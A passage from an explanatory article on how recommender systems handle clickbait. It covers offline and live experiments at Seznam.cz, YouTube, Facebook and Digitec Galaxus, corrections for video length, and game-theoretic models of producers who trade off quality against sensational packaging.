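| Satisfied clicks only | 0.0294 | −11.7% | 0.0799 | −2.2% |
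| Wen and colleagues' method | 0.0329 | −1.2% | 0.0814 | −0.4% |
| Reordering by like/click ratio | 0.0367 | +10.2% | 0.0831 | +1.7% |

The poor result from training on satisfied clicks is surprising, because the test also consisted of satisfied clicks. With unlimited data, training on the same label as the test should help.

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in score to the small amount of post-click feedback. Based on the published totals, excluding clicks held out for testing, the model trained on satisfied clicks had about a third as many TikTok training clicks as the ordinary model. On Adressa it had about two-thirds as many, and its score fell much less. The unsatisfied clicks were evidently useful too, since someone who opens a disappointing gardening video has still shown an interest in gardening.

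Reordering needs far less information. It uses the ordinary model to learn each person's interests from all the clicks, and needs post-click feedback only to estimate one number per item. That estimate can use the clicks of everyone who opened the item, whereas a personal preference has to be learned from a single user's history.

Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the amount of data fully explains the difference, which they could have done by training the ordinary model on a random third of the TikTok clicks. If that model had done as badly as the one trained on satisfied clicks, the smaller amount of data would be the likely cause. They also suggest that both training methods suffered because MMGCN lacked a direct path from exposure features to the score, which their counterfactual method adds.

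### Training on purchases instead of clicks

Results on stored data may not hold on a live service. YouTube's engineers relied on live experiments for final decisions about the recommender because live results didn't always match offline tests (Covington, 2016).

In *Clicks Versus Conversion*, Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025) trained three models to rank the "similar items" on product pages and tested them on live shoppers at the Swiss online retailer Digitec Galaxus. One model predicted clicks, another predicted which products shoppers would add to their carts, and the third predicted purchases. A fourth group of shoppers saw products ordered only by how similar they were to the one on the page, based on other shoppers' visits. The test ran for twelve days from 30 April 2025, and each group saw the recommendations about 1.8 million times.

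The purchase model increased the value of goods sold by more than five times as much as the click model did, while slightly reducing the CTR. The ratio is uncertain because the click model's own effect on sales wasn't statistically significant. Comparing the two models directly is more informative, and the purchase model's advantage in sales was significant in that comparison. The click model didn't significantly raise the CTR either, apparently because the similarity ranking already captured what people tended to click.

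Unlike Wang and colleagues, Weiss and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data: three million records of a product being shown. They took these from twelve weeks of activity, using only displays of the recommender in which at least one product had led to the relevant action. The purchase data contained 470,868 purchases, slightly more than the 416,092 clicks in the click data. A small shop couldn't collect that many purchases, and Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that it may have to rely on clicks. Earlier tests for their own shops had shown that more click data no longer improved the click model.

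Ratings and page traffic were among the most important features for predicting clicks, while recent sales and whether the shopper had seen the product before mattered more for predicting purchases. A recommender could therefore get credit for recommending products that shoppers already intended to buy, although all the models led people to new products about equally often. A purchase also does not prove that the shopper was satisfied, since the product may disappoint them when it arrives.

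### How YouTube changed its objective

In 2012, YouTube replaced clicks with time watched as its main signal for choosing related and recommended videos. Its announcement, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, compared relying on clicks to recommending a television programme because many people had briefly switched to its channel. It said clicks would still count. YouTube extended the change to search that October.

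YouTube later reported that views had immediately dropped by 20%. In August 2012, it said that total viewing time had risen at once. If both statements refer to the same viewing, the average time per view must have risen by more than 25%. Perhaps fewer people were opening misleading videos and leaving, or the system was recommending longer videos. YouTube took the extra viewing as a sign that people were happier, but its announcement included no direct measure of satisfaction.

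YouTube later became less confident in watch time. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that it had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. In 2021, YouTube acknowledged that people sometimes stay up late watching videos they would rather have skipped. It described a measure called valued watchtime, which counts the time spent on a video only if the viewer rates it four or five stars. Because most people don't answer surveys, YouTube trains a model to predict their ratings.

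YouTube checks those predictions against survey answers that it kept out of training. This measures how well the model predicts ratings from people who answer the surveys, but not from people who don't. Valued watchtime still favours longer videos. A 20-minute video rated four stars counts twenty times as much as a one-minute video rated five.

The 2019 multitask ranker combined these signals. *Zhao 2019*, a set of notes on the paper by Kumthekar and colleagues, groups clicks and viewing time as signs of engagement, and likes and shares as signs of satisfaction. Wikibase Personal data's *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* quotes the paper's explanation that no single behaviour reflects a video's true value to the user, so the system combines its predictions into a final score. YouTube was still using a multitask ranker in 2023, when Gilmer, Wei and colleagues studied how to stop training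 from breaking down as such models grew larger, in *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems*.

The weight of each signal can vary between viewers. Tubefilter (2021) reported that YouTube might rely on total watch time for one person and the share of a video watched for another, because some people are satisfied after watching small parts of videos.

As of 2026, YouTube says in its help pages that the system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. YouTube tells creators that it considers whether people choose a video, keep watching it and enjoy it. It also lists satisfaction surveys among its primary signals, alongside watch history, likes, dislikes and "Not interested" selections. YouTube doesn't publish the weights it gives these signals, so outsiders can't tell how far a poor predicted rating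 would offset an attractive thumbnail.

### Correcting for a video's length

*Alleviating Video-Length Effect for Micro-video Recommendation* (2023) found in data from Kuaishou and WeChat that longer videos tend to have higher average viewing times. A system trained on watch time can therefore learn to favour length itself, much as a click model learns to favour attractive titles.

Yi's correction, Deconfounding Causal Recommendation, asks how likely a person would be to finish a video if its length didn't depend on who made it or what it was about. For user *u* and a video with other features *v*, it averages the model's predictions over every possible length *d*:

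$$\sum_{d} P(\text{finish} \mid u, v, d)\; P(d)$$

*P*(*d*) is how common each length *d* is in the data. In an invented example, half of all videos last 15 seconds and half last 60 seconds.

| Video | Actual length | Chance of finishing at 15 seconds | Chance of finishing at 60 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 15 seconds | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Y | 60 seconds | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

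At their actual lengths, X has a 0.80 chance of being finished and Y has a 0.50 chance, so X ranks first. Averaging each video's chance of being finished over both lengths puts Y first, because this viewer would be more likely to finish Y than X if the videos were equally long.

Calculating every prediction for every length would be slow, so Yi gives each length its own expert within the model. Adding the method to an existing recommender, the neural factorization machine, made its predictions of people's preferences more accurate with little extra computing time. However, the model must estimate how people would respond to a 60-second version of X, which doesn't exist. Some viewers may also want short videos because they have only a minute to spare, and the correction would ignore this.

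*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) instead keeps the direct effect of length in its prediction of watch time, because people do spend longer on long videos. It corrects for the influence of length on which videos the service shows, because repeated training could amplify a bias towards long videos. However, a service that ranked by the corrected watch time could still favour long videos, because the prediction rises with length.

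### When the video starts by itself

Feeds such as YouTube Shorts play each video without waiting for a click. Search Engine Journal (2026), a trade publication, claims that the Shorts algorithm measures whether viewers stay past the first two or three seconds. It gives no source, but YouTube tells creators that viewers decide in the opening seconds whether to stay.

The opening then does much of the work that a thumbnail does elsewhere, and the formula becomes

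$$P(\text{satisfied view}) = P(\text{stays}) \times P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{stays})$$

Viewers decide whether to keep watching a video before they have seen the rest of it. A model trained on that decision will favour striking openings, even when the rest is disappointing. Training on a later signal, such as whether the viewer finishes, takes more of the video into account but also favours short videos.

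Autoplay gives the service some information about people who would never have clicked, because they see the opening anyway. But when someone swipes away after two seconds of a one-minute video, the service learns almost nothing about whether they would have enjoyed the rest.

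## What happens when a live service acts against clickbait?

The feed at Seznam.cz already ranked items by predicted time spent after the click as well as by predicted CTR, but clickbait still got through. Hundreds of professional publishers and thousands of other creators supply the feed. Blahut and colleagues, engineers at the company, report that without further controls, some publishers exploit the ranking and a few items come to dominate the stream. The engineers therefore tested four ways of demoting clickbait, each on live traffic.

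### Scoring the titles

All four methods use the same classifier, a language model similar to Google's BERT. Seznam.cz trained it on a large set of titles that people had labelled. It gives each title a clickbait score from 0 to 1, and the engineers kept it unchanged throughout the tests.

The classifier receives only the title, so thumbnails don't affect its score, which measures the title's wording rather than readers' disappointment. It may give a low score to a false headline that is soberly worded and a high score to a teasing headline on a good article.

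Blahut and colleagues don't report how accurate the classifier is. Its accuracy affects both the intervention and the measured result, because they also used its scores to count how much clickbait people saw. A fall in that count shows that the feed contained fewer titles the classifier marks as clickbait, even if some of those marks were wrong.

### Four ways to use the score

The simplest method leaves the model alone and multiplies each item's final score by a factor that depends on its clickbait score *c*:

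$$f(c) = (1 - w) + \frac{w}{1 + \left(\frac{d}{1-d}\right)^{1 - \frac{2(c-h)}{l-h}}}$$

The curve is a sigmoid that falls from near 1 to a floor of 1 − *w* as *c* rises. Most of the drop happens between the control points *h* and *l*, and *d* sets how close the curve is to 1 at *h* and to the floor at *l*. Seznam.cz used *h* = 0.1, *l* = 0.5, *d* = 0.03 and *w* = 0.6. With these settings, an item keeps 98% of its score when *c* is 0.1, 70% when *c* is 0.3 and 42% when *c* is 0.5, close to the floor of 40%.

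If a service ranked by CTR alone, the full penalty would cut video A's score from 0.20 to 0.08, about level with video B's. The penalty would be the same if most people who clicked A enjoyed it, because the curve doesn't depend on what happens after the click.

The second method, the shallow tower, comes from *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, the 2019 paper on multitask ranking. During training, the clickbait score enters through a small side branch of the network, and the branch's output is added to the main model's output:

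$$\text{training: } \sigma\big(m(u,i) + s(c)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{ranking: } \sigma\big(m(u,i) + s(0)\big)$$

Here *m* is the main model and *s* is the side branch. If clickbait wording explains some of the clicks in the log, the side branch can account for them, and the main model is less likely to learn the same pattern. When the service ranks items, it sets every clickbait score to zero, as though no title were clickbait.

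This closely resembles the additive versions of counterfactual recommendation, which also train an extra path and then remove its contribution. In Wang and colleagues' method, that path receives all the exposure features, whereas the side branch at Seznam.cz receives only one number. The main model can still learn a title's appeal from the item's other features or its click history. The engineers also tried giving the model the clickbait score as an ordinary input, and training it to make the score hard to recover from its internal representation, but the side branch worked better than either.

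The third method changes what the model learns by adding a term to the loss. Blahut and colleagues print the term as

$$L_R = \ln\!\left(\frac{1-c}{c}\right) \times (2p - 1)$$

where *p* is the predicted CTR. The printed sign is wrong for a loss. For a title with a clickbait score of 0.9, the logarithm is about −2.2, so the term is 1.98 when *p* is 0.05 and 1.32 when *p* is 0.20. Training minimizes a loss, so the model would learn to predict more clicks for clickbait and rank it higher. The term does what Blahut and colleagues intend only as a reward, which training would maximize. Heavy clickbait fell sharply in their test, so their software presumably used the opposite sign.

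With the sign corrected and a weight γ on the extra term, setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives

$$p - r = 2\gamma \,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-c}{c}\right) p\,(1-p)$$

where *r* is the true click rate. The prediction falls below the true rate for titles that score above 0.5, and rises above it for titles that score below 0.5. Suppose video A's title has a clickbait score of 0.9, video B's has 0.1, and γ is 0.15. The model then predicts about 0.127 for A instead of 0.20, and 0.175 for B instead of 0.08. B ranks first, but neither number is an accurate forecast of clicks any more.

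Training of this kind can apply the extra term only to items people have already seen. The fourth method, reinforcement learning, avoids that limit by sampling articles from the whole catalogue. One network, the critic, learns to estimate the reward for each recommendation. Training then adjusts the recommender (the actor) to increase that reward. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, keeps the recommender close to a frozen copy of the original model. The approach adapts methods companies use to tune chatbots to people's preferences. Blahut and colleagues define the reward as −*L*<sub>R</sub>, so the printed sign would again favour clickbait.

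### What changed in the feed

Seznam.cz randomly assigned users to the ordinary feed or to one of the altered versions. It also included an A/A variant in each test, a second group with an unchanged feed, which shows roughly how much two groups differ by chance. The changes below are calculated per user and relative to the ordinary feed. A lower bounce rate is an improvement.

| Method | Heavy-clickbait impressions | Clicks | Time spent | Bounce rate |
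|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty curve | −77.9% | −2.9% | −1.5% | −3.3% |
| Shallow tower | −12.1% | −0.6% | +0.8% | −0.3% |
| Extra loss term | −81.4% | −14.7% | +2.2% | −13.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | −43.5% | −14.6% | −3.2% | −6.1% |

Blahut and colleagues favour the penalty curve, which removed almost as much heavy clickbait as the extra loss term but reduced clicks by a fifth as much. The curve's shape may explain much of the difference. It is nearly flat for clickbait scores below 0.1, so it hardly changes the order of plainly worded titles. The logarithm in the extra loss term keeps growing as the score approaches zero, so a title that scores 0.01 gets about twice the boost of one that scores 0.1. The model trained with that term may therefore have promoted the dullest titles over slightly livelier ones that weren't clickbait.

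The shallow tower had the smallest effect, as one might expect, since it removes an estimated advantage without adding a penalty. It was also the only version that raised the CTR, by 0.9%. Blahut and colleagues note that they can't control how strongly it acts. They might be able to do so by subtracting a multiple of the side branch's output, much as Qiu and colleagues do for product pictures with the setting λ.

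The drop in clicks was probably a real loss, because some of the missing clicks would not have ended in disappointment. If 200 of every 1,000 clicks in the ordinary feed ended in a bounce, the same users would make 853 clicks and bounce 148 times with the extra loss term. That is 52 fewer bounces, but also 95 fewer clicks by people who stayed. With the penalty curve, there would be 12 fewer bounces and 17 fewer clicks by people who stayed. Clicks by people who stayed would have risen only if the ordinary bounce rate was above about 57% for the extra loss term, or 48% for the penalty curve. Blahut and colleagues published only relative changes, so the actual rate isn't known.

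The people who stayed may have got more from what they read. With the extra loss term, clicks fell but total time rose, so time per click rose by roughly 20%. Users also seem to have scrolled further, perhaps looking for something they wanted to open. The changes in clicks and CTR imply that they saw about 9% more items with the extra loss term and 18% more with reinforcement learning.

Blahut and colleagues found that only some clickbait titles have many bounces, so some of the lost clicks probably led to articles that readers liked. A penalty based on wording treats titles with many bounces the same as titles whose readers stay. A service could instead reserve the full penalty for titles with both a high clickbait score and a high bounce rate, but it would have to wait for clicks before it could judge a new article.

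Blahut and colleagues report no confidence intervals and say only that they chose the size and length of each test with statistical significance in mind. The large falls in heavy clickbait are unlikely to be due to chance, but the shallow tower's changes of less than 1% might be. The tests also didn't include a survey to ask readers whether they preferred the altered feeds.

The tests also could not show how publishers would react. Seznam.cz randomized users, so each publisher's articles appeared in both the ordinary feed and the altered ones at the same time. Publishers had little reason to rewrite their titles for a penalty that affected only part of their audience, and they might behave differently if it applied to everyone.

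### Facebook's demotions

Facebook's measures against clickbait relied first on readers' behaviour and later on wording. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, explained that posts with teasing headlines got many clicks, so the News Feed showed them to more people and placed them higher. In a company survey, 80% of the time people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

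Facebook began to use two signs of disappointment: whether people came straight back after clicking a link, and how many people clicked compared with how many liked, discussed or shared the post. Digiday, a trade publication, objected that the first sign could also hurt publishers that deliver the news efficiently. Any test based on reading time has the same weakness.

Peysakhovich and Hendrix write in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) that Facebook's earlier change had "helped", but that publishers' Pages still relied on clickbait headlines. In August 2016, Adam Mosseri, who then managed the News Feed, told an interviewer that Facebook received thousands of complaints a day about clickbait, according to Reuters' *Facebook's News Feed to show fewer 'clickbait' headlines* (2016).

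Facebook responded by building a classifier. Its staff labelled tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait by checking whether each one withheld information that readers needed or exaggerated the story. Software then found phrases that were common in those headlines and rare in others, much as a spam filter does. As a hypothetical example, if a phrase appeared in one of every 50 clickbait headlines but only one of every 5,000 others, finding it in a headline would multiply the odds of clickbait by 100. If a tenth of all headlines were clickbait, a headline with that phrase would have a 92% chance of being clickbait.

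At first, Facebook demoted links from Pages and websites that consistently posted clickbait. An occasional classifier error matters little under that approach, but it can demote a source's accurate posts and miss a misleading post from a source with a good record. *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017) announced that Facebook would also judge each post individually. It would detect headlines that withhold information separately from those that exaggerate, which it had found worked better than looking for both at once. By the end of 2018, Facebook had extended the demotions to ten more languages.

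The two categories need different evidence. A headline such as "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS…" visibly leaves out the answer. A person has to know something about apples or read the article to recognize that "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" is an exaggeration. A system based on phrases can only detect the style that exaggerated headlines tend to share.

None of Facebook's three announcements includes a measured effect on clickbait, clicks or satisfaction. The complaints in 2016 show that the first change hadn't solved the problem, but they don't show whether there would have been more complaints without it.

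### Removing videos and withholding money

A demoted post stays on the service, but YouTube's rules allow it to remove a video. Its *Thumbnails policy* forbids thumbnails that lead viewers to expect something the video doesn't contain. In December 2024, YouTube said it would enforce its rules more strictly against the "egregious clickbait" described earlier, starting in India. At first it would remove videos without issuing strikes, the formal warnings that count against a channel, and focus on new uploads. In its policy log in January 2025, YouTube added elections and politics to the subjects of special concern and said it would extend the stricter enforcement to more countries within months.

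YouTube's standard is closer than a title classifier to the definition of clickbait used here, because it depends on whether the video delivers what its title or thumbnail promises. It is also narrow, since it prohibits the video about the invented resignation but not a dull video with an accurate, exciting title. Removal suits clear deception better than disappointment, which is a matter of degree, because a wrong decision takes down the whole video instead of only reducing its impressions.

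YouTube's December announcement set out a plan but reported no results. In January 2026, YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026) described its existing systems as "very successful in combatting spam and clickbait", but gave no figures and didn't explain how YouTube had judged their success. The letter mentioned these systems as a foundation for reducing low-quality AI-generated videos.

YouTube can also leave a video up but stop its creator from earning money on it. Social Media Today's *YouTube refreshes Studio and updates video guidance* reports that the company issued new guidance on what could lose this income, including channels that seek views with emotionally manipulative material such as animals in distress. Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said that viewers disliked such channels and that the wording of the underlying rules hadn't changed. This measure targets the content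 of videos, so it would also apply to some with accurate titles.

Besides its ranking methods, Seznam sets conditions that publishers must meet before the recommender scores their articles. In a report on the website of the European Union's disinformation code, Seznam says that every news site in its feed must hold a rating from the Czech Foundation for Independent Journalism, and that it enforces a policy limiting clickbait headlines.

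### Showing part of the video first

In March 2026, YouTube began testing a feature called "Discover videos with Previews" with a small share of its Android users. According to the company's description, quoted by Social Media Today, a person who taps a card on the home page sees five to ten short, engaging moments from videos that YouTube was already recommending, and can then watch a video in full or save it for later. Android Authority's *YouTube's new experiment could be a nightmare for clickbait* (2026) suggests that the aim is to combat clickbait, but notes that YouTube didn't say so. YouTube gave no results when it announced the test.

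Showing some of the content before people click is an older idea. YouTube's *Video previews* describes three-second clips that played when a computer user held the pointer over a thumbnail. In 2014, Facebook began to favour a link format that displayed the beginning of the article, partly because it helped people decide whether to click. El-Arini and Tang reported that links in this format got twice as many clicks as links in photo captions. The measured effect was on clicks, not satisfaction, and the format also differed in other ways, such as being easier to tap on a phone.

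Penalties and removals change which items people see, but leave them to choose by the title and thumbnail. A preview changes what they know when they choose. It turns part of the content into an exposure feature. If *t*<sub>1</sub> is the part in the preview and *t*<sub>2</sub> is the rest, the earlier equation becomes

$$P(\text{click} \mid u, e, t_1, t_2, b) = P(\text{click} \mid u, e, t_1, b)$$

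Clicks now depend on some of the content, so a model trained on them can learn something about which content people want. The rest of the video still does not directly influence the click.

Suppose a preview deters a fraction *d* of the people who would have been disappointed, and none of those who would have enjoyed the video. The arithmetic is the same as for disappointed viewers who avoid a channel's next video, so video B again overtakes video A when *d* is above about 0.78. But the preview works before people click, and doesn't require them to remember the channel.

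A preview can also help an item with a dull thumbnail. Video C gets 20 clicks per 1,000 impressions, 18 of them from people who enjoy it. If a preview showed its appeal to 50 more people who would enjoy it, C would get 70 clicks, 68 of them from people who enjoy it. Lowering A's score could give C more impressions, but it wouldn't make the people who see C more likely to click.

The benefit of a preview depends on which moments it shows. Three striking seconds from a tedious hour could mislead as much as a thumbnail. If YouTube chose clips by how often people then opened the video, its system would learn to pick moments that attract clicks, and the attribute shortcut would reappear in the previews. A random excerpt would be harder to exploit but might show a pause or an advertisement. To find out whether previews help, YouTube would need to compare satisfied clicks or survey answers between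 people who see previews and people who don't. Total clicks wouldn't be enough, because a useful preview could lower clicks on some videos and raise them on others.

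## How do producers respond when attractive packaging earns recommendations?

The tests at Seznam.cz couldn't show how publishers would change their titles, or perhaps their articles, if a penalty applied to everyone. Researchers study such reactions with game theory, which models how people choose what suits them best given what others do. Two such models deal directly with clickbait. Field evidence comes mostly from news publishers on Facebook and creators on YouTube.

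### A choice between quality and gaming effort

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model producers who can raise engagement through quality, which also increases the user's benefit, or through gaming effort, such as writing a sensational title, which reduces it. The same item can be high in both quality and gaming effort.

The game has four stages:

1. Two or more producers each make one item, choosing its quality *q* and its gaming effort *g*.
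2. A user arrives, with a certain tolerance for gaming.
3. The service sets aside any item whose benefit to this user would be negative, and recommends whichever remaining item has the highest engagement.
4. The user consumes the item if its benefit is zero or more, and otherwise leaves.

The producer of the recommended item earns 1. Every producer pays the cost of making an item, whether or not anyone sees it.

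In the simplest version, everything is linear:

$$\text{benefit} = q - \frac{g}{t} + \alpha, \qquad \text{engagement} = q + g, \qquad \text{cost} = q + \gamma g$$

Here *t* is the user's tolerance, α is the benefit of an item made with no effort, and γ is the effort that one unit of gaming takes. Immorlica and colleagues assume γ is below 1, because making a post more sensational may take only a few words, while checking its facts takes time.

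Suppose *t* and α are both 1 and γ is 0.1. An item with quality 0.5 and gaming 1.5 has an engagement of 2 and costs 0.65 to make. The user's benefit is zero, so the user stays. Reaching the same engagement through quality alone would give the user a benefit of 3, but no producer would make that item because it would cost 2 and a recommendation earns only 1.

Gaming alone would cost the producer even less, at 0.2, but the user's benefit would be −1 and the service wouldn't recommend the item. A producer who offers no quality can use at most one unit of gaming before the user leaves. Each further unit requires another unit of quality to offset it.

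This is why quality and gaming rise together. Immorlica and colleagues study Nash equilibria, in which no producer could do better by changing only their own choice. They prove that if all users have the same tolerance and gaming takes some effort or money, an item with more gaming is at least as high in quality as one with less. A sensational title therefore doesn't indicate a poor article, because a good article can include more gaming before the user leaves. If users' tolerances differ, this holds among items aimed at the same kind of user, but not necessarily across all items.

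In equilibrium, producers have to vary their choices, because a rival could beat any predictable item by adding slightly more gaming. With two producers and the values above, each one's gaming ranges from 0 to about 1.82. The item with quality 0.5 and gaming 1.5 wins 65% of the time, just enough to cover its cost of 0.65.

### The check on Twitter data

Immorlica and colleagues tested the predicted link between quality and gaming using Milli and colleagues' survey data from 1,730 Twitter users. They measured gaming by readers' ratings of how angry a tweet's author seemed, and quality by the tweet's number of favourites.

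In the engagement-ranked feed, the rank correlation between a tweet's anger and its number of favourites was 0.13 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match), which is statistically significant but weak. The correlation was 0.09 among political tweets and 0.05 among the rest. Both figures are lower than the overall one, so part of the overall correlation probably comes from political tweets being angrier and also getting more favourites. In the chronological feed, the correlation was 0.14 for political tweets and close to zero for others.

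The choice of measures is a bigger weakness. Favourites are a form of engagement, so if anger attracts them, the correlation would be positive even if angry tweets were no better than calm ones. The data also don't measure how enticing a title is or how good its article is.

### Ranking by engagement, by quality or at random

Immorlica and colleagues compare engagement ranking with two alternatives. In one, the service ranks items by quality alone, which is an ideal case because services usually can't observe quality directly. In the other, it picks at random from the items the user would accept. For two producers and the values used above, their equilibrium formulas give these averages:

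| What the service recommends | Engagement | Quality | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item with the most engagement | 2.03 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| The item with the highest quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| A random item | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Random recommendation gives producers no reason to invest in quality or gaming, so users get the baseline benefit of 1. Under engagement ranking, producers invest in quality, but they also add gaming until users get almost no benefit. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random recommendation whenever users are alike and the baseline benefit is positive. If users differ, either method can be better for them. In a version of the model based on watch time, they found cases with two kinds of user in which engagement ranking did better than random recommendation.

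Engagement ranking produces much more engagement than quality ranking in this example, and it never produces less when users are alike. It can produce less when users differ. Suppose gaming is free, half the users tolerate almost none of it, and the other half have a tolerance of 0.5. An item with enough gaming to win the tolerant users drives the others away, so each producer has to aim at one group. With only half the audience to gain, producers have less reason to invest in quality. A quarter of the time, both producers aim at the tolerant group, and the other users find nothing they will accept.

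Average engagement in this case is about 0.41. If the service ranked by quality, both producers would compete for every user, and average engagement would be 0.67. Immorlica and colleagues prove the result for a large number of user types, and their numerical estimates suggest that it holds for two or more types.

Their most surprising result concerns the cost of gaming. One might expect producers to turn to quality when gaming becomes more expensive, but users end up consuming less quality. With a tolerance and baseline benefit of 1 and two producers, the formulas give:

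| Cost per unit of gaming | Average quality consumed | Average user benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.27 |

A recommendation earns a producer 1, so no producer will spend more than that in total. Gaming is still a cheaper way to gain engagement than improving quality, and the more producers spend on it, the less they have left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that services make gaming cheaper, for example by publishing how they rank items so that producers don't waste effort finding out.

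The last column of the table, however, shows that the user's benefit rises as gaming becomes more expensive, because the drop in gaming helps users more than the drop in quality harms them. The theorem covers the quality users consume, not their benefit. In this example, a service that cared about its users would want gaming to be expensive.

The model also leaves out clicks that users regret, because it assumes the user and the service both know an item's benefit in advance. Video A, which disappointed 170 of the 200 people who clicked it, couldn't attract those clicks in this model. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that real users can't always judge an item before consuming it. When they apply the model to clickbait on YouTube, they assume a user quits the service when an item's benefit is negative, but the service still knows in advance which items would cause this. Gaming effort in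 the model is therefore more like an irritating style that users tolerate than a title or thumbnail that misrepresents the content.

### When the service learns the item's value after the click

In *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023) account for clicks that leave the user disappointed. They start from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In their version, the strategic click-bandit, the options are items whose producers react to how the service chooses.

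The service first announces its selection rule. Each producer then sets their item's click rate *s*, anywhere from 0 to 1, by making its description more or less enticing. The choice costs nothing and is final. In each round, the service recommends one item, and the user clicks it with probability *s*. After a click, the producer earns 1 and the service observes a reward between 0 and 1, such as a satisfaction rating. Each item's average reward, μ, is fixed. If the user doesn't click, the service learns nothing about μ.

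Producers want as many clicks as possible. The service wants clicks too, but it also wants an item's click rate to match what the item delivers. One way to express this is

$$u(s, \mu) = s\mu - \lambda (s - \mu)^2$$

The first term works like the earlier formula for satisfied clicks. By itself it would always favour a higher click rate. The second term, with weight λ, penalizes a click rate that is out of line with the reward. The click rate the service likes best is

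$$s^*(\mu) = \left(1 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)\mu$$

With λ at 5, an item with an average reward of 0.8 should have a click rate of 0.88, which gives the service 0.672 per round.

Knowing every item's true value isn't enough to get this result. If the service always recommends the item with the highest reward, that item's producer risks nothing by raising the click rate to 1, and does so. The service then gets 0.6 per round.

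The service could instead recommend whichever item gives it the highest *u*. If the closest rival has a reward of 0.7, that rival can offer a *u* of at most about 0.51, so the leading producer can still choose a click rate of 1 and keep first place. A closer rival limits the exaggeration. With rewards of 0.75 and 0.725, the leader can raise the click rate to about 0.91, above the 0.825 the service would prefer. In either case the service loses a fixed amount every round, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

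### Removing producers who exaggerate

Kleine Buening and colleagues add a threat. Their rule, UCB-S, keeps a list of active items and always recommends the one with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward. This estimate is the average observed reward plus a margin:

$$\bar{\mu} = \hat{\mu} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{m}}$$

*T* is the total number of rounds and *m* is the number of clicks on the item so far. The margin gives little-known items a chance and shrinks as evidence accumulates. The service also calculates a range of plausible values for the item's reward and another for its click rate, replacing *m* with the number of recommendations for the click rate. If every plausible click rate is too high, or every one is too low, for every plausible reward, the service permanently removes the item. If it has removed every item, it chooses at random from all the original items for the remaining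 rounds.

The margins protect honest producers from bad luck, so a producer who sets exactly the click rate the service prefers has at most a 1 in *T*² chance of removal. The margins also delay the removal of dishonest producers. Suppose *T* is 50,000, λ is 5, and a producer whose item has a reward of 0.75 chooses a click rate of 1. If the observed averages match the true values, the service must recommend the item about 3,100 times before removing it. It would never detect an exaggeration of less than about 0.045, even if it recommended the item in every round.

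Producers can therefore exaggerate slightly without being caught, and in equilibrium they do. The producer of the best item would lose the most if it were removed, and the service recommends that item often enough to measure its click rate precisely, so the rate stays closest to the preferred rate. Producers of worse items expect fewer recommendations and may exaggerate more.

Strategic regret is the total amount the service loses compared with always recommending the best item at its preferred click rate. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *K* items, the regret of UCB-S in every Nash equilibrium is at most of the order

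$$\sqrt{K\,T \ln T}$$

If the service runs for 100 times as many rounds, this limit grows only a little more than tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per round falls to roughly a tenth. The paper also proves that no rule can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(*KT*), so UCB-S is close to the best possible by this measure. These results describe how fast the loss grows but don't give its size for a particular service.

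In simulations, four producers had items with rewards of 0.75, 0.725, 0.7 and 0.675. Each started with a click rate of 1 and adjusted it after each of 20 periods of 50,000 rounds, in whichever direction seemed likely to bring more clicks. Under UCB-S, the best item's click rate settled close to the preferred rate for that item, while the other items' click rates stayed further above their preferred rates. Under the standard version of the rule, which never removes items, all four click rates stayed near 1.

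UCB-S did worse than the standard rule at first because it removed the exaggerating producers, ran out of items and had to choose at random. Its losses fell well below those of the standard rule only after the producers had adjusted. A real service would have to accept poor recommendations for a while, and the threat of removal would work only if producers believed the service would carry it out.

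### Differences between the two models

In the click-bandit, a user can click an item and get little from it, which the model of quality and gaming rules out. But the click-bandit assumes that an item's title doesn't change its average reward. In practice, a title also affects who clicks, so exaggerating it could lower the average reward. The click-bandit represents the harm from exaggeration only through the penalty in the service's formula.

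Producers in the click-bandit model also can't improve their items, so we can't use the model to predict whether a threat against exaggeration would lead to better articles or only plainer titles. Immorlica and colleagues do let producers choose quality, but in their model the service doesn't need to learn what each user would accept because it already has that information.

UCB-S can also remove items whose click-through rates are too low. Suppose a service wants each video's click-through rate to be a tenth of the share of clickers who enjoy it. Video B meets this target exactly, with a click-through rate of 8% and 80% of clickers enjoying it. The service would remove video A, whose rate is 20% when it should be 1.5%. It would also remove video C, which has the dull thumbnail, because its rate is 2% when it should be 9%, even though a larger share of clickers enjoy C than A or B. In the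 model, C's producer could choose a higher click-through rate, but many real producers wouldn't know how to make a better thumbnail.

Both models assume that producers understand how the service chooses. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that producers never revise their titles during a run, and they leave open whether the threat would work if producers could revise them. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to producers who misreport their items' features to the service. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) proposes scoring new videos from their footage alone, because creators can easily change titles and covers.

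### Thumbnails on YouTube before watch time

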